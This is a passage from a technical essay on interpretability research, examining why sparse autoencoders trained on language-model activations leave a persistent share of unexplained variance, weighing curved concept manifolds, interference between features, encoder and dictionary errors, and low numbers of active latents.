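The missing structure could include concepts that vary continuously, which a model may represent along a curve or surface, called a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed in one such concept. The days of the week formed a loop, and colours lay on a curved surface. The model also seems to use these shapes. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

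A circle shows how such a feature can cause error. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, and the vector's angle in some plane encodes the time of day. The SAE has N latents for this feature, with directions evenly spaced around the circle, and only one of them may be active at a time. If the nearest direction is at an angle φ from the vector, the best value for its latent is cos φ, which leaves a residual of length sin φ. The largest possible φ is 180°/N. If all times of day are equally common and N is at least 2, the average squared residual is

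½ − N/(4π) × sin(2π/N)

Since the vector has length 1 and averages to zero around the circle, this is also the FVU for the feature on its own.

| Latents N | Average squared residual | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 18% | 50% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 15% |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

For large N the average is about 3.3/N², so doubling the number of latents cuts the error to a quarter. A single circle therefore can't produce a plateau. Features with more dimensions come closer to producing a plateau, because covering them takes many more directions. On a sphere in D dimensions, the error with one active latent falls roughly as N^(−2/(D−1)). Ten times as many latents cut a circle's error to a hundredth, but only roughly halve the error in eight dimensions. The total error from many such features could easily look like a power law plus a constant.

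This calculation assumes that only one latent can be active at a time. If two can be active, three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, because every point lies between two of them. The error therefore comes from combining one direction per latent with pressure to keep few latents active.

The older ReLU design has such pressure built in. Four latents at right angles can reconstruct the circle exactly, usually with two of them active, and the sum of their values averages 1.27. With many finely spaced latents, a single active one with a value near 1 is enough. The penalty on the sum of the values therefore favours fine spacing, even though it leaves a small residual. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on a circle, the total loss kept falling slightly as the SAE covered the circle with dozens of latents, each active on a short arc.

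Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. For a feature with D dimensions and at most k active latents, the number of directions needed to reach a given error grows exponentially in (D − k)/k. Once k reaches D, only D directions are needed. They also prove that the same penalty makes the natural solution, with D perpendicular directions, unstable, because training can always reduce the loss by moving away from it towards many near-duplicates.

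### Curves that use up latents

Curved features could also cause error indirectly. If an SAE uses more and more latents to cover a common curve finely, it has fewer left for rare features, which then stay in the error. Michaud and colleagues model this by assuming that the loss on a curve falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents devoted to it. They compare β with α, the exponent for how quickly features get rarer. The number of features learned grows in proportion to the SAE's width if β is larger than α, but most new latents go to the common curves if β is smaller. In a simulation with one curve and otherwise ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

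They could not determine which case applies to real SAEs, because nobody knows the true α or β. On artificial spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions, β was about 0.05, low enough to cause trouble for almost any plausible α. But this held only when the feature always had the same strength. When they let the strength vary between 0.5 and 2, which is more realistic, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, apparently because the SAE had learned one latent for each end of each axis.

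A likely reason is that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent has a fixed threshold. A latent that is active on a short arc at one feature strength is active on a wider arc when the feature is stronger and may never be active when it is weaker, so spacing latents finely stops working. TopK latents only compete with one another, and doubling the feature's strength doubles all their readings, so the same latents stay active. The reassuring result may therefore not carry over to TopK SAEs, including the ones behind Gao and colleagues' formula.

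Michaud and colleagues also looked for near-duplicate latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2. If thousands of latents crowded onto a few curves, many would point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. In some of the SAEs for layer 12 of the 2B model, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. They examined these pairs in one SAE and found that the neighbours were dead, meaning never active in a sample of over 250 million tokens. This is decent evidence against extreme crowding, though not against more moderate crowding.

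### What trained SAEs do with curved features

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curved feature. In "capture", the same small group of latents is active everywhere on the curve and spans the feature's subspace. In "shattering", each latent covers its own stretch of the curve. In "dilution", which lies between the two, many overlapping latents are active at once, and no small group of them is enough to represent the feature.

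They first tested TopK SAEs with 512 latents on artificial data containing 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, they shattered the shapes, and with more, they diluted them. They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64, 128 or 256 active latents, and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct each known curve. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which means these SAEs diluted the curves. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that were active on every tenth year, which encoded the last digit, and others that encoded the decade.

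This doesn't show that curved features cause much of the error. Bhalla and colleagues only analysed SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, and they note that an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the curves somehow. They mainly object that the curves are hard to find among the latents. Dilution matters for the error because it wastes active latents. If an SAE uses ten latents on a concept that needs two, it has eight fewer for everything else on that token.

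One way to test the idea is to change the autoencoder's design. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE gives each dictionary unit several directions, so one active unit can reconstruct any point in a plane or a larger subspace. The encoder keeps only the strongest few units, and a penalty reduces the number of unneeded directions. On a circle, a sphere and a helix placed in 64 dimensions with 5% noise, five standard kinds of SAE spread each shape over tens to hundreds of near-duplicate latents, while the new design used one unit per shape. On the open language models GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, they report that it matches or exceeds standard SAEs with about half the training tokens.

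That is a useful saving, but it isn't evidence about the plateau. One active unit with two directions stores two numbers per token. Two ordinary active latents store just as many and can also reconstruct a circle exactly. We could conclude that curved features account for much of the error only if a subspace SAE left far less error than an ordinary SAE while storing the same number of values per token.

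In Gao and colleagues' formula, the constant falls only from 20% to 18% when L0 rises from 32 to 128, which suggests that simple curves are not the main cause of the plateau. If most of the plateau came from circles and other shapes that each lacked one or two active latents, quadrupling the active latents should remove much more of it. Something spread over many dimensions would more easily explain such a slow decline.

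### Curvature and the plateau across layers

Zaher and colleagues tested whether the shape of the activations predicts how well SAEs perform at different layers. They used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The two main properties they measured at each layer were the intrinsic dimension and curvature of the activations. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally. To measure curvature, they fitted a flat patch to each activation's nearest neighbours and calculated how much the share of variance outside the patch rose in a larger neighbourhood. A larger rise meant higher curvature.

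Only six layers, three per model, had SAEs of enough different widths to fit a constant. In both models, the constant was higher at layers with higher curvature and higher intrinsic dimension. This is suggestive, but with so few layers, the orders would match in both models by chance one time in 36. The widest Gemma Scope SAEs are also the furthest from finishing training, which probably inflates the estimated constants.

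Across all layers, they fitted a power law without a constant. In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation in how fast error fell with width. Most of this seems to reflect the missing constant, since a layer whose error levels off at a high value appears to improve slowly if the formula has no plateau. At the three 2B layers where they could fit both formulas, the exponent without a constant fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, but with a constant it stayed between 0.38 and 0.40.

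To separate the two properties, they trained TopK SAEs on 150 artificial shapes in 128 dimensions, with 32 active latents and widths from 256 to 4,096. Among shapes with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error remaining at the largest width, curvature explained 51% and intrinsic dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat shapes almost without error. So curvature can leave error that is hard to remove, even though each dataset contained a single shape and therefore no crosstalk between separate features. (Latents that crowd together along a curve could still misread one another.)

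It is less clear that curvature raises the plateau in Gemma. The two properties rise and fall together across its layers, but the curvature measure may also respond to dense noise. A patch with a fixed number of dimensions fits a small sample of noise better than a large one, so the share of variance outside the patch grows as the neighbourhood gets larger, even if nothing is curved. Dense noise could therefore raise both a layer's curvature score and its plateau.

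### When the dense part is crosstalk

Someone who thinks the error is interference can accept nearly all of this and reply that the dense part came through the model route, as crosstalk written by earlier layers. Engels and colleagues' model doesn't rule this out, because they define the dense part by exclusion, and calling it "dense" tells us how many small contributions it contains but not whether they came from interference.

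In the earlier estimate for this route, a layer that let through 5% of each false reading produced leaks with about 9% of the squared length of the true features. For the leaks to make up 19% of the total variance, the layer would have to let through about 8%. A wide enough SAE could have a latent for every leaking feature, but most of those latents would have to be active at once, so extra width hardly helps, as with Gaussian noise. Dense leaks and Gaussian noise therefore produce the same plateau, and no scaling law can distinguish them.

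Model size doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. Gao and colleagues found that, with L0 fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family need wider SAEs to reach the same FVU. The relative size of crosstalk depends on the ratio of features to dimensions, which nobody knows for these models. Larger models have more dimensions, but presumably also more features.

Crosstalk does differ from other dense structure in its cause, since it depends on which features were active in earlier layers. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with a linear map from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer. The map explained between 6% and 10% of the error. This low figure is some evidence against crosstalk, but a linear map would miss any crosstalk that had passed through a nonlinear step such as a ReLU. The part it did predict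 could equally be real features that the earlier layers had computed and the layer-20 SAE had not learned.

It would be more informative to remove one active feature from an earlier layer and measure how the error changes at a later one. If the dense part is crosstalk, the error should change slightly along the directions of many unrelated features, and most along those whose readings overlapped with the removed feature. If the dense part is a separate signal, we would not expect the changes to follow the overlaps. The removed feature would also need to be mostly unrelated in meaning to the others, because otherwise the model might have learned to compute them from it.

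The same test would be cleaner in a small network trained on artificial data with known features. Researchers could subtract the true features from the activation and check directly whether the remainder consists of the network's readout errors.

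## The case that the autoencoder makes the error

An SAE can also leave error on features it has learned. This is the introduced error in the three-part split, and it can occur when the SAE assigns the wrong strengths, chooses the wrong latents, or has the wrong directions in its dictionary. If most of the dark matter is introduced error, we can learn more from it about SAEs than about language models. Some of the mechanisms below require overlapping features, but others also work on perpendicular ones, so interference can explain only part of the introduced error.

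### Shrinkage

The penalty in an older ReLU SAE lowers every active value by λ/2 if the active directions are perpendicular, as in the earlier example with one feature. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 0.2 loses half its strength, and anything weaker than 0.1 disappears. The effect on FVU is small if most features are strong. If 60 features of strength 1 each lose a tenth of their strength, the resulting FVU is only 1%.

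TopK and JumpReLU SAEs don't penalise the size of latent values. Even so, Engels and colleagues found that the reconstructions of Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs are about 10% shorter than the activations. This isn't necessarily shrinkage, because an SAE without shrinkage would also produce reconstructions that are too short. When the latent values minimise the squared error, the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction. By Pythagoras, a reconstruction that leaves 19% of the activation's squared length unexplained is then 10% too short, since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9.

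Engels and colleagues also checked whether the linearly predictable part of the error merely reverses shrinkage. If it did, its cosine similarity with the activation would be near 1. It was around 0.5, so shrinkage is at most a minor cause of error in current SAEs.

### One-step encoders

For a given dictionary and number of active latents, some choice of latents and strengths (a code) reconstructs the activation x best. Finding that code is the sparse coding problem. An SAE instead applies one learned encoder to every activation, which is much faster but can give a worse code. The amortisation gap is the extra reconstruction error that results. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that this gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

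In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that the usual encoder, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function, can't recover the features exactly when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together. This holds even when there are enough dimensions for a better method to recover them.

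In the example of three directions in a plane, the first latent's encoder direction must be perpendicular to w₂ to read feature 1 correctly whenever feature 2 is also active, at any strength. It must also be perpendicular to w₃ to read feature 1 correctly alongside feature 3. But w₂ and w₃ span the plane, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a latent with a zero encoder direction can't read feature 1 at all.

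In tests on artificial data, no amount of training data let SAEs match a method that learned its dictionary using FISTA, an algorithm that improves each code in many small steps. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes these tests, which used 100 features in 47 dimensions, with 10 features active at a time. With 1,000 training samples, the FISTA method's average correlation with the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98.

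The amortisation gap is largely the same thing as interference on the encoder route, since both terms describe an encoder that misreads overlapping features. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the gap. The ratio of active features to dimensions is about 0.2 in these tests, while 60 active features in Gemma 2 9B would make it 0.017. Since the FVU from random crosstalk grows at least in proportion to this ratio, a gap that is large in a toy model may be small in Gemma.

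### Too few active latents

An SAE can make errors even when features don't overlap. Suppose two perpendicular features have strength 1 whenever they are active. Only feature 1 is active on 40% of tokens, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. The SAE can use only one latent per token. With the correct dictionary, it omits one feature whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.4. A dictionary with one latent along feature 1 and another pointing halfway between the two features reconstructs every token exactly, but it has no latent for feature 2.

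These probabilities come from an example in *Sparse but Wrong*, where David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result. If two perpendicular features sometimes occur together and the SAE can use only one latent, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the squared error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

They found the same in a larger toy model, with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions and an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an average L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct. SAEs that started at an L0 of 2 and moved up to 11 during training kept many wrong latents, while those that started at 20 and moved down ended with the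 right ones.

One variant squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so that they had to overlap. Mixing makes the latents' directions more similar to one another. Even with this overlap, the directions were least similar at roughly the true L0.

A low L0 produces error because the SAE can't use all the latents it needs, and training then distorts the dictionary to reduce that error. Neither effect is interference, so if the L0 of real SAEs is too low, part of their error would remain even in a model without superposition.

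Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the L0 of SAEs is usually too low. In SAEs they trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, small groups of latents were best at detecting known concepts when the average L0 was around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Suppose, for example, that 200 features are active, with exponentially distributed strengths, and the SAE has the correct dictionary but can use only the 60 strongest. The 140 features it leaves out hold about 12% of the variance.

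But if this were the main cause, error should fall steeply as L0 rises. In the same calculation, FVU drops from 28% at an L0 of 32 to 1% at an L0 of 128. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 gives a drop from 42% to 34% over the same range. GPT-4 may well have more than 200 active features, but no number of active features with exponentially distributed strengths would produce such a slow decline.

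### Absorption

Absorption also reduces the number of active latents, in this case when a specific feature always occurs with a more general one. Whenever "dog" is active, "animal" is too. An SAE can use two latents for every dog, or it can point its dog latent along the sum of both directions and switch the animal latent off for dogs. The second option uses one fewer active latent, but it makes the animal latent misleading, because that latent is active for cats and horses but not for dogs.

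If the strengths of "animal" and "dog" always have the same ratio, absorption causes no error. Suppose instead that "animal" always has strength 1, "dog" has strength 0.5 or 1.5 equally often, and the two directions are perpendicular. A single latent pointing halfway between them then leaves 5.6% of the squared length unexplained. Absorption is therefore probably a modest source of error, though it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret individual latents.

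### Synthetic data with nothing dense in it

On a real model, one can't use the FVU to separate these mistakes from missing structure. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ruled out missing structure by generating 100-dimensional activations as sums of features from a set of 3,200 with random directions. Features were active independently of one another, 20 at a time on average, with strengths close to 1. They added no noise, curves or other dense part. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and an L0 of 20.

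In the easier setting, where all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. In the harder setting, the most common features were thousands of times as frequent as the rarest. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

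An SAE can thus leave about 30% of the variance unexplained even when the activation is only a sparse sum of directions. For most of these SAEs, the error mixes features they never learned with mistakes on features they did learn. The two are easier to separate for TopK in the harder setting, where it recovered 43% of the features. If those are the most common features, the other 57% account for only about 1.4% of the variance, so nearly all of TopK's error comes from mistakes on features it had learned.

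Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of 20 active latents per input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They don't expect that success to carry over to language models. In their tests on Gemma 2 2B, a TopK SAE's lead over versions with random, frozen parts was no larger than that of the other kinds of SAE.

How could the other SAEs explain two thirds of the variance without finding the features? A rough calculation suggests that it isn't hard in 100 dimensions. If k directions each have a cosine of c with x and are otherwise unrelated, their sum, suitably scaled, explains a share of

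kc² / (1 + (k − 1)c²)

Among 3,200 random directions, the 20 that line up best with a given x have a typical cosine of 0.28 with it. Together they explain about 63% of the variance, even though they are unrelated to the features. Real activations seem to follow the same formula. For 73,728 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, the formula predicts that they explain 41% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE of this size with its decoder frozen at random directions, and it explained 43%.

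Letting the decoder directions move, but only to a cosine of 0.8 with their random starting points, raised the explained variance to 79%, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAE. So a dictionary can be quite wrong and still explain nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

The synthetic result does not show that real SAEs make most of their own error. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical false reading is 0.45, almost half the size of a true one. Crosstalk of this size makes it very hard to choose the right latents. A model with 3,584 dimensions would need about 700 active features to be as crowded. The encoders may have failed because the features overlap so much, so the experiment is also consistent with the interference account.

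### Better codes for the same dictionary

The most direct test of the encoder is to replace it with a search for better codes and see how much of the error disappears. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind tried this in *Replacing SAE Encoders with Inference-Time Optimisation* (2024), using an algorithm called gradient pursuit. It starts with all latents at zero and repeats these steps:

1. Subtract the current reconstruction from x to get the residual.
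2. Take the dot product of the residual with every latent's direction, and add the latent with the largest one to the active set.
3. Change the values of all active latents in proportion to their dot products with the residual, by the amount that reduces the squared error most.
4. Set any negative values to zero.

The number of search rounds equals the desired L0. In the toy example with features 1 and 2 active, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the correct values are 1, 1 and 0.

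| Round | Residual at the start | Dot products | Latent chosen | Values afterwards | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 1 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | (0, 0.87) | 0, 0.75, −0.75 | 2 | 0.5, 0.75, 0 | 0.19 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.22) | 0.38, 0, −0.38 | 1 | 0.88, 0.75, 0 | 0.05 |

The one-step encoder from the toy example left a squared error of 0.25. Gradient pursuit with an L0 of 2 stops after two rounds with an error of 0.19, and a third round would reduce this to 0.05. A related method, orthogonal matching pursuit, solves for the best values of all active latents each round and would get the exact answer after two rounds. Smith preferred gradient pursuit because it runs faster on the chips used for language models, and its values are close to the best ones when directions overlap less than they do here.

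He found that gradient pursuit recovered clearly more of a one-layer model's loss than the original encoders did at the same L0. For a latent he examined closely, the two methods agreed well when the feature was strong but hardly at all when it was weak. We would expect this if crosstalk obscured weak features, though he notes that the weak values may be noise.

Engels and colleagues then applied gradient pursuit to the SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an average L0 of about 60. For each token, they allowed the search as many latents as the encoder had used. FVU fell by "3 to 5%", but they don't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. If an SAE had an FVU of 25%, a relative fall would leave about 24%, and a fall in percentage points would leave 20 to 22%. A relative fall seems more likely, because they write "absolute" elsewhere when they mean percentage points.

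Either way, most of the error remained. If the dictionary were correct and the activation were a clean sum of about 60 features, gradient pursuit should have removed nearly all of the error. If the features had random directions and equal strengths, the true readings would be near 1 and the largest of the 131,072 false ones about 0.6. The first picks would therefore be right, and each would remove some of the crosstalk that makes the next pick difficult. Features of unequal strength shouldn't be much harder, since the search removes the strongest ones first.

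Engels and colleagues refitted the best linear map from the activation to the error and found that the nonlinear error, the part this map can't predict, had hardly changed after the search. They suggest that the search mainly corrected easy, linear mistakes such as shrinkage. If the error came from random interference, the search should mainly have reduced the nonlinear error, because almost all of the error from random interference is nonlinear. Structured interference fits better, since regular crosstalk can be linearly predictable, but it would still explain only the small part of the error that went away.

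This makes it unlikely that the encoder mostly misreads a good dictionary, but there are other ways in which the SAE could be responsible:

- The dictionary may be wrong. If a low L0 or heavy overlap has turned latents into mixtures, no code can restore the original directions.
- The number of latents may be too small. The search had to use the encoder's L0 on every token, so it couldn't add features that the encoder had no room for.
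- The search may miss the best set of latents. If features 1 and 2 are active and the dictionary also has a latent pointing almost halfway between them, a greedy search picks that latent first and then needs others to correct it.

The last possibility doesn't support the random interference explanation, because random directions rarely produce such traps. It could matter in a real dictionary with many related latents.

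### Stronger searches and wrong dictionaries

Later work has produced larger gains from better codes, but mostly with unusual dictionaries. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compresses the decoder by giving each latent only a few learned numbers. With seven numbers per latent, orthogonal matching pursuit on the frozen dictionary raised the loss recovered by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama 3.2 1B. The gain was largest under this extreme compression, so it is weak evidence about ordinary SAEs.

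For ordinary SAEs, the dictionary seems to be a bigger problem than the encoder. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which running FISTA on the fixed dictionaries of trained SAEs failed to close the gap in feature recovery. It also covers SAEs trained with matching pursuit, which lets the dictionary adapt to the better codes. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs reconstructed activations better than the one-step SAEs they were compared with, but were worse at detecting known concepts with a few latents.

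Smith's experiments are further, though weak, evidence that low L0 damages dictionaries. He trained several SAEs with different sparsity penalties and ran gradient pursuit on each dictionary. The dictionary from an SAE with an average L0 of 99 recovered the most loss, even when gradient pursuit could use only about 20 latents. This doesn't quite match *Sparse but Wrong*, where mixed dictionaries have the advantage at low L0. However, Smith measured recovered loss rather than squared error, and his SAEs used the older penalty on the sum of the latent values, which may have distorted the sparser ones in other ways.

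If each active latent has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its feature, even the best activation value leaves 19% of that feature's squared length in the error. Modest mistakes in direction could therefore explain much of the error in current SAEs, provided that other active latents don't correct them.

Training two SAEs from different random seeds could test whether wrong latent directions cause much of the error. Most latents in one SAE have no close match in the other, so the dictionaries differ enough for the comparison to be useful. If wrong directions do cause much of the error, part of the error vector should differ between the two SAEs, and averaging their reconstructions would halve the squared size of that part. The remaining error would still include a dense part of the activation and features too rare for either SAE to learn. The average uses about twice as many active latents,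 so it should be compared with a single SAE that has twice the L0. Mistakes that both SAEs share, such as mixing the same two features that often occur together, would not average out, so the test could only give a lower limit on the error that SAEs make themselves.

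## Does the error grow with the number of active features?

The size of the SAE error fits too many explanations to decide between them, but how the error changes with the number of active features might be more informative. If the error is random interference, it should be larger relative to the activation on tokens with many active features than on tokens with few. However, "number of active features" can mean three things, and the interference hypothesis makes a direct prediction about only one of them, which nobody can observe.

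### Three different counts

- The true count, k, is the number of the model's features that are active on a token.
- The latent count is the number of latents the SAE activates on that token.
- The average L0 is the latent count averaged over many tokens. It describes a dictionary, and researchers choose it when they set the sparsity penalty or the k of a TopK SAE.

Suppose a token has 100 active features. An SAE with an average L0 of 20 might use 25 latents on it, and one with an average L0 of 200 might use 220.

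The latent count is the obvious stand-in for k, but encoder mistakes change both the count and the error, so the two can appear related even when k is constant. Suppose two tokens each have 60 active features, and the encoder activates the right 60 latents on the first. If it misses 20 of them on the second, the latent count there is 40 and the error is larger, so error falls as the latent count rises. If it instead adds 20 false latents on the second, the latent count there is 80 and the error is again larger, so error rises with the latent count.

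### Comparing dictionaries

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction quality against average L0, as *Gemma Scope* (2024) does for the SAE collection of that name. Error generally falls as average L0 rises. This is not evidence against interference, even though the FVU from random crosstalk, (k − 1)/d, rises with the number of active features, k. A dictionary with a higher average L0 uses more latents to reconstruct the same activations, so k does not change.

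Random interference predicts that error falls as L0 rises, until L0 reaches k, the number of active features. In the earlier setting with 60 active features of equal strength, 3,584 dimensions and 131,072 correct latents, a TopK SAE limited to 30 latents omits half the features, so its FVU is about 50%. With 60 latents, the FVU is 1.6%. With 120, the SAE fills the 60 spare places with the largest false readings, and the FVU rises to about 28%, though training would probably soften this rise by shrinking weak readings. With perpendicular features, the error would fall in the same way until L0 reached k and then stay at zero. We therefore can't use a fall in error with L0 to test for interference unless we know that L0 has passed k, and *Sparse but Wrong* gives reasons to think that many public SAEs are still below it.

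The nonlinear error is more relevant, because error from random interference is almost entirely nonlinear. Engels and colleagues measured it as a share of the activation's variance for Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths and average L0s. In the middle layers (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), it stayed roughly constant as width grew at fixed L0, and it fell as L0 rose. In the other layers they examined, it seemed to fall somewhat with width too, although there were few SAEs to compare. In a plot of 100 individual tokens from layer 20, the nonlinear error on each token mostly stayed the same as the SAE got wider.

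Like the plateau in total error, this constancy could come from interference or from any other source of error that doesn't depend on the dictionary's width. The fall with L0 probably occurs because a larger L0 means the SAE omits fewer latents. When an SAE has too few latents for a token, which ones it drops depends on what else is active, and a linear map can't reproduce that choice.

### Comparing tokens

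Comparisons between tokens test the prediction more directly, because k varies from token to token. Engels and colleagues kept about 247,000 tokens from 300 passages of 1,024 tokens in the Pile, a large collection of text. They used linear regressions to predict the length of the error vector on each token, with SAEs for Gemma 2 9B that had 131,072 latents and an average L0 of about 60. The number of active latents predicted this length significantly less well than the full activation did. So did the activation's length and the model's loss on the token. The token's identity also did worse, except in the first few layers.

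This comparison is uneven, since the full activation supplies 3,584 numbers and the latent count only one. The latent count may also be a poor measure of k. Even so, the result is some evidence against random interference, under which the error should depend mainly on how many features are active and how strongly, not on which ones.

Across the SAEs that Engels and colleagues tested, a linear readout of the full activation explained 70 to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. The readout was probably using which features were active, and not only a better count of them than the SAE provides. If there are 131,072 equally common features with random directions, and the number of active features, k, averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20, I calculate that the best linear readout of k explains only about 15% of its variation. There are far more features than dimensions, so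 the readout can't give every feature the same weight, and the uneven weights make the count inaccurate. Counting gets easier if a few features are much more common than the rest, so this isn't conclusive. Features the SAE didn't learn and structured interference both fit this pattern better than random interference does.

The latent count is also a weak predictor of how much the errors affect the model's output. In GPT-2 small, replacing an activation with its reconstruction disturbs the predictions more than random noise of the same size as the error does, and this excess correlates only weakly with the latent count. Even this correlation may be indirect, because the latent count also correlates with how well the reconstruction lines up with the activation. A token's excess is much more closely related to its excess at other layers.

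### Unusual text

One can also change the text deliberately and see what happens to the latents. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and then gave it stories with typos. The model reads text one character at a time, so typos don't change how the text splits into tokens. The SAEs use the older ReLU design, which lets the number of active latents vary freely.

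Putting a typo in every word of a story raised the number of different latents active anywhere in it by nearly 30% in layer 6. In Llama 3.1 8B, putting typos in 75% of the words in benchmark questions raised the corresponding number by up to 10.2%.

These counts cover whole passages, though. If 100 tokens have 40 active latents each, the passage could contain anywhere from 40 to 4,000 different latents. Typos could therefore raise the passage's count by making the latents more varied, without raising the count on any token. Suresh and colleagues report counts for single tokens in another experiment, where they gave Llama 9,938 jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model break its safety rules. Successful jailbreaks had more active latents on the last token of the prompt than unsuccessful ones.

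They also report that unusual text often has a larger reconstruction error. But most of their results use an "energy score", which adds the squared error, divided by its median on the training data, to a term for the active latents that gives more weight to rare ones. In the TinyStories model, the average score rose from 528 on clean text to 569 when half the words had typos, and it was 600 on Shakespeare. One can't tell from these averages how much of the increase came from reconstruction error.

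Separate figures for the error wouldn't settle the matter either. The TinyStories SAEs were trained on text without typos, so their dictionaries would lack any features that typos activate. These missing features would increase the error on text with typos even if no two features overlapped. If typos also made the model activate more features, interference would add to the error.

In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that harder or less familiar inputs made the last layer's activation sparser in several language models. This seems to be the opposite result, but their measure of sparsity is unrelated to the number of active features. It is the share of the activation's squared length in its largest coordinates, for instance the top 10%. A single feature whose direction is spread evenly over all coordinates gives the least sparse activation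 possible by this measure, while several features that each lie along one coordinate give a very sparse one. The effect was also much weaker in the middle layers, where most of the SAE results above come from.

### Growth without interference

Error can grow with the number of active features when the features don't overlap, so even a perfect measurement of k would not show whether interference causes the growth. Michaud and colleagues derive this for features in perpendicular subspaces, assuming that each latent responds to only one feature and has a direction within that feature's subspace. By Pythagoras, the squared error on a token is then the sum of the squared errors on its active features, so twice as many features produce about twice the squared error.

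If the error comes from interference, its square should roughly quadruple when the number of active features, k, doubles, because the earlier calculation put the squared error from crosstalk at k(k − 1)/d. The table compares this growth, for d = 3,584 dimensions, with the error from unlearned features, which make up a fifth of the active ones in this example, and the error from a dense part with a fixed squared length of 6.

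| True count k | Crosstalk | Features not learned | Dense part | Total squared error | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 8 | 6 | 14.4 | 31% |
| 60 | 1.0 | 12 | 6 | 19.0 | 29% |
| 80 | 1.8 | 16 | 6 | 23.8 | 28% |

The total squared error rises with the number of active features, k, mostly because of the unlearned features. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) falls because the dense part becomes smaller relative to the activation. Crosstalk also grows with k, but it causes neither trend. A plot of squared error against k could therefore make crosstalk look like the main source of the error, while a plot of FVU could hide its growth.

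### Other things that vary with the count

More active features usually make the activation longer, and longer activations tend to have larger absolute errors. A theorem in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) bounds the difference between the activation's squared length and the sum of the squared feature strengths. The bound is loose, since with 131,072 features it is useful only if every overlap between feature directions is below about 1/131,000. For random directions, the difference is usually far smaller than the bound allows. With 60 active features of strength 1 in 3,584 dimensions, the squared length typically differs from 60 by only 1.4.

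In real models, however, the activation's length may have little to do with the number of features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that between 70% (in Gemma 2 9B) and 99.9% of the variance in middle layers lies along a single direction, because a few coordinates take extremely large values on some tokens. An SAE can reconstruct this direction almost perfectly and still do badly on everything else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Any comparison of FVU with the number of active features therefore needs to exclude this direction. Dropping the first token of each passage isn't always enough. It cut the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

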